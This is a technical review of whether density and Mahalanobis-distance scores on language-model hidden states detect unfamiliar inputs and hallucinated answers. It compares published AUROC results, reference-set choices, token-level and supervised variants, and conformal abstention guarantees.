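A density model instead estimates p(x) = p(s) p(b), which includes the background. Density should therefore be better at detecting changes of style, while a classifier's confidence should depend mainly on meaning. The experiments largely supported this. Perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 dataset pairs with a change of background, and confidence was better on both pairs with a change of meaning. Some of the results are below. SNLI and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another.

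| Familiar set | Unfamiliar set | Main change | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 | Not applicable |
| Four encyclopedia categories | Ten other categories | Meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 | Not applicable |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
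| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Background | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 |

Perplexity detected the business reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier trained on film reviews was slightly more accurate on them than on film reviews. When the classifier was trained on business reviews and tested on film reviews, detection was just as good, but accuracy fell by 9.3 points. Perplexity alone could not have shown which classifier would lose accuracy.

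Repetition made the density score unreliable, much as plain backgrounds had for the image models. Adding "and true is true" five times to MNLI examples gave an AUROC of 0.196, because language models give repeated phrases high probabilities. Film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the verdict were also hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.535 for perplexity and 0.637 for confidence.

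Distances in a classifier's hidden states can detect some changes of meaning, because training arranges those states by label. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, trained RoBERTa to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 types. Mahalanobis distance detected requests outside those types with an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for softmax confidence. It missed some requests that were closely related to the trained types. For example, it accepted a request to read a friend's text message because the 150 types included sending one.

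### Choosing a reference set for a web-trained model

These early experiments used small models trained for one task on data the researchers had. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the summarization and translation work. Hidden-state distances again beat perplexity in summarization, but the plain output distance detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of only 0.627, down from 0.944.

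In translation, perplexity did about as well as the plain output distance, with an average AUROC of 0.723 against 0.715. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than an article has summaries, so harmless variation affects perplexity less. This does not explain why perplexity did so badly in the earlier translation test. The new translator had trained for 100,000 steps instead of 2 million, which may have contributed to the difference.

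They also showed that averaging hidden states over a text can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose familiar texts have one token at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Their method, AP-OOD, learns to give some tokens more weight than others. It raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.884 with plain distance to 0.989 in summarization, but only from 0.710 to 0.748 in translation.

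Large language models pose a more basic problem, because it is unclear what to measure distance from. Hofmann and colleagues note that the training data are often proprietary and so broad that text outside them is hard to find. Training also has several phases, so it is unclear which data count as familiar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained from scratch on simple generated stories, then added typos to the inputs to be sure that some were unfamiliar, since those stories should not contain typos.

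Even when the training data are available, fitting a single peak to separate clusters can cause the same problem as in the image models. If half of a model's training texts cluster around −10 on some axis and half around 10, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 101. A text at 0, unlike anything in training, then gets a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, while a typical training text at 10 gets 100/101 ≈ 0.99. Such gaps between clusters become more likely as the training data get broader.

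Hofmann and colleagues tried broad training data as the reference for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a large public mixture of texts called the Pile. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar set | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from the 4chan forum | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
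| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

Plain distance detected unfamiliar text less well than perplexity on average, and it rated the 4chan posts as more familiar than the familiar text. AP-OOD did much better, so the hidden states contained useful information that plain distance missed. But Pythia-160M is very small by current standards, and this test did not measure whether the model's answers were right.

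The usual alternative is to choose a narrower reference set. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. With no further training of the models, Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of at least 0.991 when the unfamiliar texts came from a different kind of dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.896 for the smallest model and 0.951 for the largest when both sets came from one collection of banking requests, with half the request types in the reference set and the other half in the unfamiliar set.

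This is good evidence that distances still work for detecting text that differs from a chosen reference set. But the choice of set determines what counts as unfamiliar. When the reference set was film reviews, one example of unfamiliar text was "Who was the first American in space?" A model trained on most of the web has probably seen the answer, Alan Shepard, many times.

Another approach, from *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), divides a text's likelihood under a finetuned model by its likelihood under the original model. The original acts as the background model, so the method doesn't need the original's training data. The ratio can help a system decide whether to send a question to the finetuned model or the general one.

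Recent tests on code also found no score that works in every setting. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), likelihood detected a change of language in code-generation tasks with an AUROC of 0.993. For changes over time, the best score, a distance between encoder representations, reached only 0.676.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that broad training makes many kinds of text more familiar to a model. But the model can still fail when the facts or rules change. For example, a question about a law passed last week may look like thousands of earlier legal questions.

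## Density scores on language model answers in a comparison of 46 measures

Most of the tests so far were about detecting unfamiliar images or texts. A score used to decide when a chat model should say "I don't know" has to pick out wrong answers. Agnimo and colleagues tested how well 46 uncertainty measures do this, including three density scores. The density scores were usually among the worst, and on some tasks hallucinated answers scored as more familiar than good ones.

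### Three models and four tasks

The researchers used Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Each task had 1,000 examples for fitting the scores that need a reference set and about 2,000 for testing. The last column shows the range of error rates across the three models.

| Task | What the model does | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summarizes a text, answers questions about it or turns data into prose | Any passage that the supplied material contradicts or fails to support | 57–67% |
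| PreciseWikiQA | Answers short factual questions without seeing the Wikipedia article | A wrong answer | 86–93% |
| LongWiki | Writes long answers on Wikipedia subjects | Too few supported claims or too many unsupported ones | 74–89% |
| NonExistentRefusal | Answers questions about invented things | Accepting that the thing exists | 83–96% |

People marked the errors in RAGTruth, and a larger language model judged the answers in the other three tasks. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking of the 46 measures.

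PreciseWikiQA is the most direct test of whether density reveals missing facts. The models answered only 7% to 14% of its questions correctly, and the researchers excluded responses in which a model declined to answer.

LongWiki errors are harder to interpret. Each answer's score combines the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 2 × 1 × 0.3125 / (1 + 0.3125) = 0.476, which counts as an error because it is below 0.5. Over 99% of Llama 2 13B's answers reached the 256-token limit, and they averaged only 19 claims, so the model's errors partly reflect that limit.

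### From hidden states to a score

For each model and task, Agnimo and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, as in the summarization tests. They fitted a single Gaussian to the vectors for the 1,000 reference answers and computed each new answer's Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's centre. A larger distance is supposed to mean greater uncertainty.

Hofmann and colleagues showed that averaging can hide differences between texts. If a wrong date changed the vector of one token in a 200-token answer, the average would move by only 1/200 of that change.

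For the relative version, the researchers fitted the background Gaussian to general web text. Suppose one answer is at a distance of 60 from the task's centre and 75 from the web text's centre, while another is at 70 and 95. The second answer is more uncertain by plain distance (70 against 60), but the first is more uncertain by relative distance (−15 against −25).

The robust version first compresses the vectors into fewer dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, which can follow curved patterns in the data. It then estimates the centre and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of reference answers, so that outliers have little effect. For example, the reference values 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 6.7, so a new value of 8 is 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. Without the 20, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.05,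 so the new value is more than five standard deviations away.

Compression also helps when data is scarce. The hidden states of the two smaller models have 4,096 numbers each, but 1,000 vectors can vary around their mean in at most 999 directions. The measured variance in the other 3,097 directions is zero, so the plain formula would divide by zero. Software has to adjust the covariance to avoid this, and the adjustment affects how much those directions contribute to the distance.

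### Results

Mahalanobis distance and relative distance each ranked among the bottom five measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and the robust version did in 7. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models, with answer length in tokens as a baseline.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
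| Relative distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust version | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

On short factual questions, Mahalanobis distance was no better than guessing with any of the models. Sequence probability, which is computed from the models' token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.71 on the same answers. Across all combinations of model and task, a density score beat sequence probability only once, with Mistral on LongWiki, where the robust version scored 0.58 and sequence probability scored 0.52.

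The results on invented things varied most between models. This table also shows how many of the 2,000 answers were refusals.

| Model | Refusals | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Robust version | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 335 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

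With Mistral, a fabricated answer was closer to the centre of the reference set than a refusal in 74% of pairs, and had the lower relative distance in 79%. A system that withheld the most distant answers would tend to discard the refusals first and show users the fabrications.

The researchers also combined the percentile ranks for distance and perplexity. This had improved the selection of summaries and translations, but here it performed almost identically to perplexity alone, with the same average AUROCs of 0.44, 0.64, 0.57 and 0.43 on the four tasks. One possible reason is that the percentiles came from the reference answers. If nearly every test answer lay further from the centre than all the reference answers, each would get a distance percentile of 100, and only perplexity would affect the ranking. The shortage of reference data makes this plausible.

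Earlier studies had found similar weaknesses. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) warned that density scores cannot identify ambiguous questions that resemble the reference data, and in most of its tests the prediction-rejection ratio of Mahalanobis distance was close to zero. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) reported poor results for most density scores on a wider range of tasks. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods …* (2025) called the published performance of such scores "notably low" and proposed adapting them. The first two of these studies and the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues are not fully independent, because all three used the software toolkit that *LM-Polygraph* introduced.

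### Why hallucinations might look familiar

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may look ordinary because they come from the same model as the correct answers. They add that the results may depend on choices such as the reference data and the layer. Errors from strong associations with a familiar subject could also produce ordinary-looking hidden states.

This explains an AUROC of 0.50, as on PreciseWikiQA, but not one of 0.27. For the AUROC to fall that far below 0.50, the errors must have looked more typical than the good answers. The explanations below are inferences from the published figures.

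Refusals were rare and probably used phrases that other answers didn't, such as "I'm not familiar with that". Density scores are good at detecting such changes of style. If Mistral's reference answers were like its test answers, about 94% of them were fabrications, so the centre of the reference set would be close to a typical fabrication.

Suppose that fabrications all lie at one point along some axis and refusals at another, and that a share f of the reference answers are fabrications. Their squared Mahalanobis distances along this axis are then:

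Fabrications: (1 − f)/f

Refusals: f/(1 − f)

For Mistral, f is 0.94, so the formula puts fabrications at 0.07 and refusals at 15. The figures are 0.04 and 27 for Llama 2 7B, and 0.2 and 5 for Llama 2 13B. The measured AUROC is lower where the predicted gap is wider, so the order of the three models fits the explanation. But the formula puts refusals further out for all three models, so it cannot explain why Llama 2 13B had an AUROC above 0.5.

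PreciseWikiQA also supports this explanation. Most of its reference answers were probably wrong too, but the researchers excluded refusals from the test, and a wrong year looks much like a right one. A reference set full of errors may therefore reverse the score only when good answers look different from bad ones.

Longer answers can lie closer to the centre because their vectors are averaged over more tokens. If the token vectors were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of their average would be proportional to 1/n for n tokens, so the expected squared distance from the centre would be a quarter as large for a 200-token answer as for a 50-token answer.

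In practice, tokens in the same answer share a subject and a style. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is proportional to:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.118 for 50 tokens and 0.1045 for 200. The longer answer then has 89% of the shorter one's squared distance, rather than the 25% it would have with no correlation, so even a modest correlation removes most of the effect of length.

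Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, reached a similar conclusion about embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. They proved that averaging brings vectors closer together, but their experiments showed that variety within a text predicted this crowding better than length did. For k sentence vectors of length 1 with an average cosine distance of C between them, the length of their average is:

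√[1 − C(k − 1)/k]

The average of ten sentence vectors has length 0.91 when the sentences are similar (C = 0.2) and 0.53 when they are varied (C = 0.8). A rambling fabrication could therefore be closer to the centre than a focused answer with the same number of words.

Answer length could matter on RAGTruth, where longer answers contained more hallucinations. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.23. The low value for Mahalanobis distance would be expected if long answers lay closer to the centre.

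But length does not explain the results on the other tasks. On LongWiki, answer length was unrelated to errors, yet Mahalanobis distance still had an average AUROC of 0.40. When Llama 2 13B answered questions about invented things, its fabrications were longer than its refusals in 87% of pairs. Averaging should have made the fabrications look especially familiar, but this was the only case where distance was clearly higher for the wrong answers.

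Vashurin and colleagues grouped answers by length, which provides another check. The table shows prediction-rejection ratios, combining seven datasets and two models.

| Answer length in characters | Mahalanobis distance | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 3–6 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| 7–24 | −0.48 | 0.67 |
| 25–85 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| 86–138 | −0.23 | 0.54 |
| 139–210 | −0.18 | 0.38 |
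| 211–1,000 | −0.14 | 0.26 |

Differences in length do not fully explain the negative ratio for Mahalanobis distance. If they did, the ratio should be close to zero when answers of similar length are compared. It remained negative in six of the seven length groups, and the worst result was for answers of 7 to 24 characters.

Those length groups still combine different datasets, and RAGTruth alone combines three kinds of writing task, so distance may partly reflect which task an answer belongs to.

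Suppose half the answers are descriptions of data, which lie close to the centre, and 80% of them contain hallucinations. The other half answer questions, lie further out and contain hallucinations in 40% of cases. Two thirds of the hallucinated answers are then descriptions, compared with a quarter of the good answers. Even if distance has no relation to errors within either half, its overall AUROC is:

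(⅓ × ¼) + ½ × (⅔ × ¼ + ⅓ × ¾) = 0.29

This is close to the measured 0.27, although the percentages are invented. When Ren and colleagues pooled several sets of summaries, differences between the sets made distance look better than it was. Such pooling can also make distance look worse.

### Why reversing the score is not a solution

On RAGTruth, reversing Mahalanobis distance would raise its average AUROC from 0.27 to 0.73. For each of the three models, the reversed score would match or beat the token count and every other uncertainty measure used in its intended direction. The hidden states evidently contained something related to errors on this task, but the original AUROCs show that the correct direction varies.

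| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LongWiki | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Someone who tested the two smaller models on invented things would reverse the score, but the reversed score would have an AUROC of only 0.40 with Llama 2 13B. Reversing it would barely help on PreciseWikiQA, where missing facts matter most.

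Whether a density score ranks answers better or worse than chance can depend on how researchers grade the answers. *LM-Polygraph* tested Llama 2 7B on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. Mahalanobis distance had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.31 when answers were graded by word overlap with the reference answer, and −0.30 when they were graded by similarity to it as measured by another language model.

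Choosing the score's direction therefore requires graded answers for each model and each kind of question. Density was attractive because it did not need graded answers, and anyone who has them could train a probe to predict errors directly. A reversed score would also be a strange basis for abstention, because the model would decline whenever its answer looked typical. If the score mainly reflected length, the model would withhold long, accurate answers along with the bad ones.

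### How far the results extend

All three models are small and old by current standards. The researchers had to use them because RAGTruth has human error labels only for answers from a fixed set of models. Their results do not show that every density score must fail, since a larger reference set, a different layer or a reference set without wrong answers might work better. Agnimo and colleagues advise against using these scores without first checking them on the task in question.

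Mahalanobis distance could also give better results on newer models simply because fabrications had become rare. If a model refused 90% of questions about invented things, refusals would dominate its reference set. In the simplified example above, a fabrication would then have a squared distance of 9 and a refusal 0.11, so Mahalanobis distance might detect the fabrications very well.

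## Attempts to improve density scores on language model activations

Agnimo and colleagues arguably tested a poor form of density. They averaged each answer's hidden states into one vector and fitted a Gaussian to reference answers, most of which probably contained errors. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods …*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Their scores outperformed every established score they tested, which is the best evidence for density. But much of the improvement depends on graded answers, which density was supposed to make unnecessary.

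### Scoring each token

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 11 datasets, including news summaries, medical questions, maths problems and trivia. When they computed Mahalanobis distance from whole-answer vectors, the prediction-rejection ratio was usually close to zero or negative, and the relative and robust versions did no better. These scores did better on the maths problems, but still did not beat sequence probability. Taking the vectors from inner layers did not help either.

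One likely reason is that averaging discards the variation between an answer's tokens. If an answer has token vectors t₁ to tₙ with the average m, and d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference centre, then:

average of d²(tᵢ) = d²(m) + average of (tᵢ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (tᵢ − m)

A whole-answer score uses only the first term on the right. Averaging the distances instead of the vectors keeps the second term, which measures how the tokens vary around their average. In the earlier example from Hofmann and colleagues, familiar tokens lay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the familiar tokens have a variance of 1 on each axis and a correlation of 0.9, they have a squared distance of about 1.05 and the unfamiliar ones 20, so averaging the distances separates the texts easily.

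The choice of reference set was another problem. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that even if a model's training data were available, the model might perform badly on some of them. They therefore measured distance from the model's own good answers, using the following procedure:

1. Have the model answer a set of training prompts, and grade the answers.
2. At each layer, fit a Gaussian to the hidden states of all tokens from answers with good grades.
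3. For a new answer, compute each token's squared Mahalanobis distance at each layer and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer, or 32 for Llama 3.1 8B.
4. Compress these numbers to ten with principal component analysis, because different layers often give nearly the same information and a regression can overfit to such inputs.
5. Train a linear regression to predict the quality of graded answers from the ten numbers.
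6. Add sequence probability as an eleventh input to the regression.

For short answers, maths and multiple-choice questions, an answer got a good grade in step 2 if it exactly matched the reference answer. For the other tasks, it had to score above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. The researchers fitted the Gaussians and trained the regression on separate halves of the procedure's data, then refitted the Gaussians on all of it. They also tested a version with relative distances.

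Averaging the distances instead of the vectors still dilutes small errors, so one wrong date in a long answer barely changes the score.

### Performance on familiar tasks

The table gives the average rank of two versions of the method among 14 uncertainty scores, over 16 comparisons on the 11 datasets. Lower is better. Both versions use relative distances. The hybrid ranks answers by sequence probability alone when the regression predicts they are safe, and otherwise combines the two rankings.

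| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on distances and sequence probability | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| Hybrid | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on raw hidden states | 5.50 | 5.19 |
| SAR, the best score based on sampling several answers | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Perplexity | 7.38 | 6.81 |
| Sequence probability | 7.81 | 8.81 |

The method is also fast. It added 5% to 8% to the time Llama needed to generate an answer, while scores that require several sampled answers added 315% to 700%.

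In a separate test, the researchers tried to detect false claims within long answers by Mistral 7B. The regression on distances alone had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for CCP, the best existing score, which uses the model's token probabilities. A hybrid of the two reached 0.750. Distance was therefore a weaker signal of false claims than token probabilities, but it contained some information that CCP did not.

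These rankings average over tasks, and distance contributed much more on some tasks than on others. The next table gives prediction-rejection ratios for Llama. For tasks the researchers graded in two ways, the table uses ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Distances with regression | Sequence probability | Both | Probe on raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
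| News summaries (XSum) | 0.389 | −0.343 | 0.372 | 0.144 |
| Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 0.351 | −0.155 | 0.372 | 0.240 |
| Maths problems (GSM8k) | 0.606 | 0.380 | 0.642 | 0.598 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.504 | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.481 |
| Questions in a conversation about a text (CoQA) | 0.324 | 0.450 | 0.419 | 0.082 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.394 | 0.687 | 0.702 | 0.522 |

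Distance helped most where sequence probability was weak or misleading, as with the news summaries. TriviaQA is the closest of these tasks to a test for missing facts, because the model has to answer from memory. Adding distances to sequence probability improved the ratio on TriviaQA by only 0.015, and by 0.018 with Gemma.

### Density or supervision?

The method uses graded answers both to choose the reference tokens and to train the regression. The hybrid also needs them to set its thresholds. Good performance depended on using only correct answers as the reference, which raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions. The distance formula stayed the same, so these gains came from the labels.

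The choice of reference also changes what the score measures. A Gaussian fitted to everything a model writes can show that an answer is unusual for that model, but one fitted only to correct answers shows whether an answer resembles those that graders accepted. Its centre therefore already contains information about correctness. The regression then learns which layers' distances predict quality and in which direction, so it can reverse a layer's sign if larger distances there go with better answers. The resulting score is a supervised probe that uses distances as its inputs.

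Distances may still be better inputs than raw hidden states. With Llama, the regression on relative distances, even without sequence probability, beat SAPLMA, which trains a small neural network on the hidden states of one middle layer, in 13 of 16 comparisons. With Gemma, the regression won only seven. SAPLMA was better on TriviaQA with both models. The regression used every layer, so some of its wins may have come from the extra layers.

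The distances did badly in a later test that left out the regression. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, tested the average relative distance of tokens on three models and six datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 and averaged 0.55, compared with 0.68 for perplexity. It beat perplexity in only one of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01.

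Vazhentsev and colleagues found that 200 to 500 graded answers worked nearly as well for supervision as several thousand on most datasets, but those answers came from the same dataset as the test data.

### Performance on unseen tasks

To see whether the method transfers, the researchers left out one dataset, trained the method on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio for Llama, averaged over the seven comparisons they reported.

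| Score | Trained on the same task | Trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on distances and sequence probability | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Hybrid | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Probe on raw hidden states | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Sequence probability, no training | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The regression lost its advantage over sequence probability on TruthfulQA, where its ratio fell from 0.353 to 0.122 while sequence probability scored 0.277. The probe on raw hidden states did much worse than the regression, which suggests that distances transfer better than hidden states.

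The hybrid kept most of its performance, but nearly all of its advantage over sequence probability came from the multiple-choice questions, where it scored 0.770 against 0.405. Without those questions, the hybrid averages 0.370 and sequence probability 0.364. The hybrid probably transfers well because it relies heavily on sequence probability. The reported comparisons exclude TriviaQA, so they do not show how the method would handle trivia after training only on other tasks.

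### Distances to correct and incorrect answers

If graded answers are available, a detector can use the incorrect ones too. Suppose we fit one Gaussian to hidden states from correct answers, with centre μ_c, and another to those from incorrect answers, with centre μ_i. If both have the same covariance Σ, the difference between a new hidden state h's two squared distances is:

d²_i(h) − d²_c(h) = 2(μ_c − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + a constant

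The squared terms in h cancel, so the score is a weighted sum of the activations. This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard supervised classifier. Comparing the two distances is therefore equivalent to using a linear probe, although each distance on its own looks like a density score.

Xu and colleagues built a more elaborate version of this comparison. They measured distances between features that describe how each hidden state changes as it passes through the model. Many of these features concern the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately and, in their view, holds most of the model's factual knowledge. The method works as follows:

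1. For each generated token, measure how much each layer's MLP contributes to the hidden state and how far the hidden state turns between steps. Also measure its angle to the average hidden state for correctly answered questions, and to the average for wrongly answered ones. This gives 252 features for a model with 32 layers.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the features of tokens from correct answers and another to those from incorrect answers, and compute a new token's Mahalanobis distance to each.
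3. Train a calibrator, made of many small decision trees, to turn the two distances and the model's own confidence in the token into a better confidence estimate.
4. Combine the estimates for all tokens into one uncertainty score, and abstain if it is above a threshold.

The researchers call correctly answered questions in-distribution and wrongly answered ones out-of-distribution. They report that hidden states for correct answers lie closer to the in-distribution direction. This is weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes errors, because they defined the groups by whether the answers were correct.

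The table shows AUROCs on short factual questions from Simple Questions Wikidata.

| Score | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative distance of tokens | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| SAR | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The method matched or beat every existing score on all six datasets with all three models. When it abstained on the most uncertain questions, an average of 75.0% of the remaining answers were correct.

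The researchers trained a similar calibrator on most of the other scores to check whether calibration explained the gains. This rarely helped much and often made the scores worse. But each of those scores gave the calibrator a single measure of uncertainty, while the researchers' own method gave it two distances that already depended on graded answers. The check also left out the token distances of Vazhentsev and colleagues. Training a probe on the same 252 features, without computing any distances, would be a more informative comparison. Without it, the results show that the features and labels are useful together, but not that density adds anything.

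### What the abstention guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses graded examples to obtain guarantees about new ones. If there are 999 calibration questions and the model should answer half of all questions, the threshold is the 500th-lowest uncertainty score. The model will then answer between 50% and 50.1% of new questions on average, provided they come from the same source.

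A second formula limits how often those answers are wrong. If 1 − α is the chosen share of questions to answer, n is the number of calibration questions, c is the number answered correctly, and 1 − β is roughly the share of correct answers that pass the threshold, then:

P(correct, given that the model answers) ≥ (1 − β) / [1 − α + 1/(n + 1)] × c/n

Suppose the model gets 600 of the 999 questions right, and 420 of those answers pass the threshold. The bound is (420/601) / 0.501 × 600/999 ≈ 0.84. This is almost the same as 420/500, the share of correct answers among the 500 that pass.

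The formula works with any uncertainty score. A random score would let through about half of the correct answers, and the bound would be about 0.60, the model's ordinary accuracy. A better score only raises the bound, so the guarantee is not evidence that a particular score detects missing knowledge.

The guarantee also requires the calibration and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A threshold set on trivia questions would therefore have no guarantee on legal ones. Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee covers only the average over all answered questions, so a model could still be wrong about most questions on one rare subject.

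Another weakness of the second formula is that it treats c/n, the accuracy measured on the calibration questions, as the model's true accuracy. The researchers set aside a tenth of each dataset for calibration, which is only about 82 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. If the model's true accuracy were 60%, the measured figure would have a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, so the bound could be several points too high. The limit on how often the model answers does not have this problem.

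### What a typicality test would check

All of these distance scores start from the idea that an answer closer to the centre is more familiar. As the image experiments showed, a point can also be suspiciously close. If hidden states really followed the fitted Gaussian in D dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances would have:

mean = D, standard deviation = √(2D)

For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the squared distance has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. Squared distances of 3,696 and 4,496 are equally unusual, since both are about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. A density score would rate the hidden state at 3,696 as more familiar, whereas a typicality test would flag both.

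*Forte* (2024), which uses typicality to detect unfamiliar images from their representations, derives a similar result for pairs of points. If two points come from the same D-dimensional Gaussian, with variance σ² in every direction, the expected squared distance between them is 2σ²D. Even two familiar inputs should therefore be far apart when D is large.

The distinction between typicality and Mahalanobis distance matters much less in few dimensions. With D = 2, the squared distance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a point at the centre is only one standard deviation below the mean. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) found that the two measures performed similarly at detecting outliers in low-dimensional data.

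Hidden states may not follow a Gaussian closely, so a practical typicality test should compare a new answer's distance from the centre with the distances of held-out reference answers, much as Nalisnick and colleagues did with image likelihoods. This test could catch answers that are too close to the centre, but it would still depend on the reference set. If most of the reference answers were fabrications, as they probably were when Mistral answered questions about invented things, a new fabrication would have a typical distance and pass.

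### Learned densities and distances between answers

A better density model might avoid the limits of a single Gaussian. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion hidden states from Llama models processing web text. The diffusion models learned the distribution of these states without assuming a particular shape. The Fréchet distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the distance between real hidden states and those generated by the largest diffusion model was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real ones.

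The researchers used their models to steer Llama's writing and to find activations that represent particular concepts. They suggest that a high diffusion loss might also flag unusual hidden states, but leave this for future work. Such a score would measure how much a hidden state resembles those produced by web text. Their models also treat each token separately, so they cannot detect unusual combinations of hidden states.

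*Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection* (Shamsi, 2026) tested a learned density directly on hallucinations. The method uses six numbers to summarize how hidden states move during generation and estimates the density of those summaries. It then finds the ridge, a path along the crest of the density, and measures how far a new answer lies from it. Shamsi reports AUROC gains of 5 to 20 points and a smaller loss of performance when graded answers are scarce. These results are promising for detecting hallucinations, but a hallucination can have causes other than a missing fact.

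Other methods compare several answers to the same question, so they need no outside reference set. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) tested whether hallucinations lie in sparser regions or further from the consensus among sampled answers. They generally did when hallucinations were a minority of the samples, but the pattern reversed completely when more than 75% were hallucinations. This is a serious problem for finding knowledge gaps, because a model that lacks a fact may get nearly every sample wrong, and a lucky correct answer would then be the outlier.

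Scoring a question by how much its answers vary can be safer. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers and measured how many different directions their hidden states covered. Ten identical vectors give a score of 1, and ten perpendicular vectors of equal length give 10. On TriviaQA, the score had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79 with Mistral 7B and the two Llama 2 models that Agnimo and colleagues had used. Hidden states can therefore help detect errors without a density estimate, but this method requires generating ten answers. Its AUROCs were at most 0.013 higher than those of semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers differ.

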